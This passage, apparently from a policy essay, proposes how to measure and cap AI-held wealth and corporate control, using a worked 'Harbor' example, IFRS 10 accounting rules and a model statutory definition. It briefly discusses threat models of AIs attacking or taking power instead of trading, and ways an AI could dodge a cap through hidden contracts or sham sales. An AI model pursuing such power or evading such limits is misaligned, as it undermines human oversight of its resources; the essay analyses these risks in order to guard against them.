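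The Federal Reserve's combination of clear thresholds and an open standard is the best model here. The thresholds would settle most cases quickly, and the standard would cover arrangements designed to avoid them. Once an AI triggers a presumption, it should bear the burden of proof, since it has the records and the examiner doesn't. Otherwise, the examiner should have to prove control. An AI that loses should normally get time to sell its holdings or give up its contracts, much as the FCC's notice gave Mission and Nexstar a year to deal with WPIX.

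An AI that wants certainty could ask for approval in advance. The dispute over WPIX suggests that approval should cover only the contracts and practices the AI disclosed.

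## Setting the amount that counts against the cap and wording the rule

An examiner who finds that an AI controls a company still needs to know how much of the company to count against the cap. In the Harbor case, a correct finding of control can add $43m to the AI's total or add nothing, depending on what the law measures.

### Gross assets, net worth and market value

Consolidating Harbor raises the AI's total from $8m to $51m before debts. After subtracting the bank loan and the human owner's $1m, the AI's net wealth is still $8m.

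An examiner could therefore prove that the AI controls Harbor and still find that the AI is $2m below a $10m cap on net wealth. If the cap instead applied to controlled assets before subtracting debts, the AI would be $41m over.

A net cap also doesn't limit borrowing. The AI and the human owner together supply $8m, or 16%, of Harbor's funding. If banks lent a larger company 95% of its funding, the same $8m would support $160m of assets, and the AI's net worth wouldn't change.

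Now suppose the land under Harbor's warehouses becomes more valuable and takes Harbor's assets to $80m. Harbor hasn't sold any land, so it has no profit to share yet. If the AI converted its note, Harbor would owe money only to the bank, and the AI's 80% stake would be worth:

0.8 × ($80m − $42m) = $30.4m

Listing the note at $7m leaves out most of this value, and consolidation doesn't add it. Under AASB's *Appendix B*, the Australian text of the guidance on applying IFRS 10, a group normally divides a company's equity according to the shares people hold today, even if the right to convert gave the parent control. While the note is unconverted, Harbor's equity is $31m, and the accounts assign all of it to the human owner, so the AI's net worth stays at $8m. An exception applies to a party whose contract already gives it an owner's returns. A lawyer might argue that Harbor's note qualifies,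 but a cap shouldn't depend on whether that argument succeeds.

Fair value, the price something would fetch in an ordinary sale, shows the gain much better. Converting becomes worth more than repayment once Harbor's assets pass $50.75m. The AI's holding and cash together exceed $10m once Harbor's assets pass $53.25m, which is only 6.5% above $50m.

The management contract has a value too. Harbor makes $2m a year, and the AI takes $1.2m of it. Suppose a human manager would do the same work for $400,000. The other $800,000 is more like an owner's income than a wage, and ten years of it is worth about $5.4m today at 8% interest. On that basis the AI has $13.4m before the land rises in value. But if the owner could end the contract next month, the extra income would be worth almost nothing.

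An examiner should value the contracts together. If Harbor sold its land at the higher price, the AI would take 60% of the $30m gain as manager, or $18m. After repaying the bank loan, Harbor would have $20m left, and conversion would give the AI $16m of that. Ignoring tax, the two contracts would bring the AI $34m.

| Measure | Harbor at $50m | Harbor at $80m | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
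| Assets to which the AI has title | $8m | $8m | Finding property to seize if the AI owes a fine |
| Net worth in consolidated accounts | $8m | $8m | Showing investors what belongs to the parent |
| Assets the AI controls, before debts | $51m | $81m | Limiting how much property an AI can direct |
| Fair value of everything it owns and all its contracts | About $13.4m | At least $31.4m | Limiting how much an AI could spend on its own goals |

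Controlled assets are worth limiting because a limit on fair value alone would miss an unpaid AI that directs $50m. Fair value is worth limiting too, since an AI with no company to run could still have a $30m swap profit that a limit on controlled assets would miss.

A company's listed assets can also understate its importance. A software company might list $3m of computers and furniture but sell for $60m. The control total should use the value of the company's listed assets or its sale price, whichever is higher.

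### California's attempt to count contracts

The closest thing to a ready-made text is California's Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1bn. Voters rejected it in November, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Opponents raised about ten times as much money as supporters and warned that rich taxpayers would leave, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the rules for counting wealth.

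The California Attorney General's full text of *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act* covers shares in a private business, loans to it and "all other contractual or noncontractual interests". To value them, an official adds the company's book value to 7.5 times its average annual profit, then multiplies the total by the percentage the taxpayer owns. That percentage is at least the taxpayer's share of the votes or other direct control. For someone with a claim on profits, it is at least the largest share they could earn, even if they haven't yet met the conditions for earning it.

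Harbor has a book value of $1m and makes $2m a year before paying the AI its share. Using the AI's 60% share of profit, the formula gives:

0.6 × ($1m + 7.5 × $2m) = $9.6m

Including its cash, the AI would have $10.6m, just over the cap. If an official treated the management contract as complete control, the percentage would be 100% and Harbor would count as $16m. The formula is crude, but anyone with a set of accounts can apply it in a few minutes.

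The text also disregards debts to related people, debts that the parties didn't negotiate at arm's length, and features of an asset that have the purpose and effect of lowering its appraised value. A cap needs similar rules, because otherwise an AI could promise $5m to a friendly company in return for nothing and deduct the debt.

In *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*, Walczak objects to using votes to measure wealth. Tony Xu, the founder of DoorDash, owns 2.6% of the company but has 57.6% of the votes. If the voting rule applied to Xu's special shares, the tax would be $2.62bn on a stake worth $2.41bn. Walczak expects that Xu would win an appeal but thinks founders with a smaller gap between ownership and votes might not.

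A cap on controlled assets would have the same problem if the state confiscated the excess. Harbor's AI is $41m over the cap but has only $8m that the state could take. An AI with too much control should instead have to give some up, perhaps by cancelling its right to convert and letting the owner dismiss it, and only an AI with too much wealth should have to part with money.

### Double counting and shared control

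Adding the $7m note to Harbor's $50m of assets would count the same money twice, because Harbor has already spent the AI's $7m on some of those assets. Consolidation avoids this by cancelling the note. Adding computers that the AI leases from Harbor would also count them twice, since they are already in Harbor's total.

If one AI manages Harbor and another can convert the note, each AI's control total should include the full $50m. If a legislature also limits what all AIs together may control, the combined figure should count Harbor only once. Fair values need no correction for double counting, because each contract belongs to only one of the AIs.

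Two AIs might instead have to agree on every important decision. Neither would then control the company alone under IFRS 10 (the IFRS Foundation's explanation of the standard has a section headed "Control is not shared"). Joint control has a separate standard, IFRS 11, which the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012) brought into EU law along with IFRS 10. Partners in a joint venture normally report only their shares of its net assets. If two AIs each owned half of a company with $50m of assets and $8m of equity, each would report $4m.

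If two AIs always agree, a cap should count the whole $50m against each of them, because together they can do whatever one could do alone. If the partner is an independent human who can judge and block the AI's proposals, it is fairer to leave the company out of the control total and count only the value of the AI's stake.

An AI may also run only part of a company. IFRS 10 treats part of a company as separate only if that part's assets are the only source of payment for its debts and the rest of the company can't use its returns. If an AI ran one of a retailer's ten warehouses, that warehouse probably wouldn't count as separate, because the warehouses share their debts and income. A cap should count the part that the AI directs, however the company arranges its finances.

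All the figures should also come from the same day. IFRS 10 lets a group combine accounts with dates up to three months apart, as long as it adjusts for significant transactions. An AI with two companies could try to hide cash by moving it between them in the gap.

### Leased and licensed assets

The recorded value of a lease is a poor guide to what should count against the cap, since the same computers can be recorded at $18.2m or nothing depending on how the contract sets the rent. A simple alternative is to multiply the asset's market value by the share of its remaining useful life during which the AI controls it. A four-year lease on a $20m computer cluster with five years of useful life left would count as $16m. A four-year lease on a $20m office building with 40 years left would count as $2m, which seems reasonable for an ordinary tenant.

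A similar calculation works for exclusive patent licences: multiply the patent's value by the share of its remaining earnings that the licence covers. If Harbor's battery patent is worth $20m and the licence covers 20% of those earnings, the licence counts as $4m.

These amounts belong in the control total. In the wealth total, the AI can deduct the rent or royalties it owes, so a lease or licence at a fair price adds very little. Computing bought by the hour would still not count, and a legislature that wants to limit it should do so directly.

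### A model definition

The definition below is a new combination of the accounting tests, the rules on ownership limits and California's text. No legislature has enacted or proposed it. It uses the $10m cap from the Harbor case, but a legislature could reasonably set a higher figure for control than for wealth.

1. An AI exceeds the cap if its wealth is more than $10m, or if the property it controls is worth more than $10m before debts.
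2. Wealth means the fair value of everything the AI owns and all its contracts, valued together, minus genuine debts to independent parties. Pay for future work counts only to the extent that it exceeds the market rate.
3. An AI controls whatever it owns. It also controls a company, part of a company, or a leased or licensed asset if it can, by any means, direct the decisions that most affect what the property earns or loses, and it either takes a significant share of the gains or decides how to use the proceeds.
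4. Votes that an AI could acquire count as votes it already has.
5. An examiner will presume that an AI controls a company if it has 25% of the votes, has a contract to manage the company's general business, or supplies a third of the company's money as well as services the company depends on. The AI can rebut this by showing that it probably lacks control.
6. If someone follows an AI's instructions, or acquired rights with its money, those rights count as the AI's.
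7. An AI must disclose any contract that could give it control within ten days of signing. Courts will not enforce an undisclosed contract in the AI's favour.
8. The examiner will recalculate both totals every year, and whenever a relevant contract or right begins, changes or ends, a party breaches such a contract, or someone retrains or replaces the AI. An AI that exceeds the cap only because prices changed or a borrower defaulted has a year to comply.

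The power test in clause 3 covers an AI that could direct a company but hasn't done so. The words "by any means" also cover advice, if the owner has no practical way to judge it or do without it. Exposure to gains is only one of two alternatives, so an AI that works unpaid but spends the profit on its own projects still has control.

Like the Federal Reserve, clause 4 ignores both exercise price and notice periods. It affects only the count of votes, so a nearly worthless option adds almost nothing to the AI's wealth. The AI can also cite the high exercise price as evidence against a presumption of control.

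The 25% in clause 5 is also the Federal Reserve's figure. The last presumption resembles the FCC's rule on loans and programming, and it draws on IFRS 10, which treats a company's dependence on someone for funding, technology or critical services as a possible sign of power over it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Scottish property law already presumes that whoever controls a digital asset owns it, unless someone proves otherwise. Control is much harder to establish for a company than for a cryptocurrency token, where it usually depends on who has the key.

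California's text required "clear and convincing evidence" to overturn its presumptions. Clause 5 sets a lower standard, because a mistake would stop an AI from doing lawful business.

The penalty for hiding a contract relies on Salib and Goldstein's argument that rights give the law something to take away. An AI that hid its note from the examiner would lose the right to sue Harbor for refusing to convert it. This works less well if the AI and Harbor's owner are friends, since the owner might honour a secret note voluntarily.

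Reassessment will also turn up some cases where the AI only appears to have given up control. Suppose the AI sells its note to a friendly company for $2m, and the buyer agrees to vote as the AI advises. Under IFRS 10, if a sale makes no commercial sense on its own, that is a sign that it belongs with another deal, and accountants may have to treat the two as one. An examiner should likewise treat the sale and the voting agreement as one deal and keep counting Harbor. If the AI really resigned as manager and gave up its right to convert, but kept the $7m as an ordinary loan, its control total would fall from $51m to $8m.

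The definition leaves out IFRS 10's exception for investment entities, which are roughly funds that hold companies only to earn a return and plan to sell them. These funds report most of those companies at fair value instead of consolidating them. If the definition kept the exception, an AI could collect controlling stakes, write an exit plan for each and try to qualify.

Under a cap of zero, clause 3 could define "controller", which the property clause considered by the Missouri House of Representatives leaves undefined. An AI could still manage property for other people, as long as those people received the gains and decided how to use them.

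### Harbor, an ordinary loan and other people's savings

Harbor's AI exceeds both limits, with $51m under its control and about $13.4m of wealth. If it gave up the note and its share of profit but kept running the company, how the limits applied would depend on who decided how to use Harbor's profit.

Suppose an AI lends $5m to a haulage company with $30m of assets. It charges ordinary interest and has two standard protective rights, to seize lorries if the company misses payments and to stop the company from taking on risky new debt. The AI supplies a sixth of the company's money and no services, so none of the presumptions applies. Both totals therefore include the AI's $5m loan but not the company's $30m of assets.

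If the haulage company defaults and the AI puts in a new manager, the AI may control all $30m until it has sold enough lorries to recover its loan. Clause 8 gives it a year to do this. Without that period, an AI couldn't safely enforce a large loan, and few AIs would make one.

A third AI invests the savings of 100 people, each with $600,000, for a fee of 0.5% a year. It directs $60m and earns $300,000 a year. The clients receive the gains, decide what to do with them and can withdraw their money at any time, so the AI doesn't control the savings under clause 3. IFRS 10 would probably treat the AI as an agent too.

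This could change if clients stopped paying attention. Cheong warns that the line between managing someone's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice", and suggests that current law may be able to do little more than let an AI pay limited expenses. A less restrictive safeguard would have each client confirm the arrangement once a year to someone other than the AI. If a client stopped replying, their savings would start to count against the AI's cap, and 17 such clients would put the AI over it.

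### The cost of counting too much

A broad definition of what counts against the cap could undermine the reason for letting AIs own property. In Salib and Goldstein's illustrative model, each trade is worth 3 points to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, so peaceful trade is better only if both sides expect at least 1,667 trades. If a cap ended useful trading after 1,000 trades, the AI could expect only 3,000 points from peace.

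The model uses invented numbers and requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides know which trade will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate on it. They then have no reason to cooperate on the trade before it, and so on back to the first. A cap that counted every contract could set a last trade, which a cap on savings alone needn't do.

Management is also one of the main services an AI can sell. If running a $12m warehouse for ordinary pay put an AI over the limit, the law would treat its work as wealth. Clause 3 avoids this, although the AI would still have to rebut a presumption.

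That paperwork could become a serious burden. Salib and Goldstein think AI rights could lead to "many billions of agreements". Even if only one in 10,000 had to be disclosed, each billion agreements would produce 100,000 filings. A legislature should exempt small contracts, and probably any AI with both totals below $1m.

Some AIs might cooperate for far less than the cap allows. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that around 10 cents a day could be enough to get cooperation from an AI that has bad goals but strongly prefers a safe income to a gamble on taking power. At that rate, the AI would need about 274,000 years to save $10m. Nobody knows how many AIs would be so cautious, and Forethought gives practical and moral reasons for paying more. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that offers of money may appeal more to an AI that is free to accumulate resources.

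Counting too little is also dangerous, since an AI could use property that the examiner missed to become too powerful to need trade. This mistake is harder to correct than counting too much, because an AI that wrongly keeps control of a large company may be hard to stop later, whereas one that wrongly loses a contract can appeal and sign another. That favours broad presumptions, as long as an AI can rebut them quickly and cheaply. Deciding cases within 30 days and letting the AI carry on its existing business in the meantime would both help.

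The regulator should also publish how often AIs successfully rebut each presumption. If 95 out of 100 AIs with management contracts turn out not to control the companies they manage, that presumption mostly applies to ordinary business, and the legislature should narrow it.
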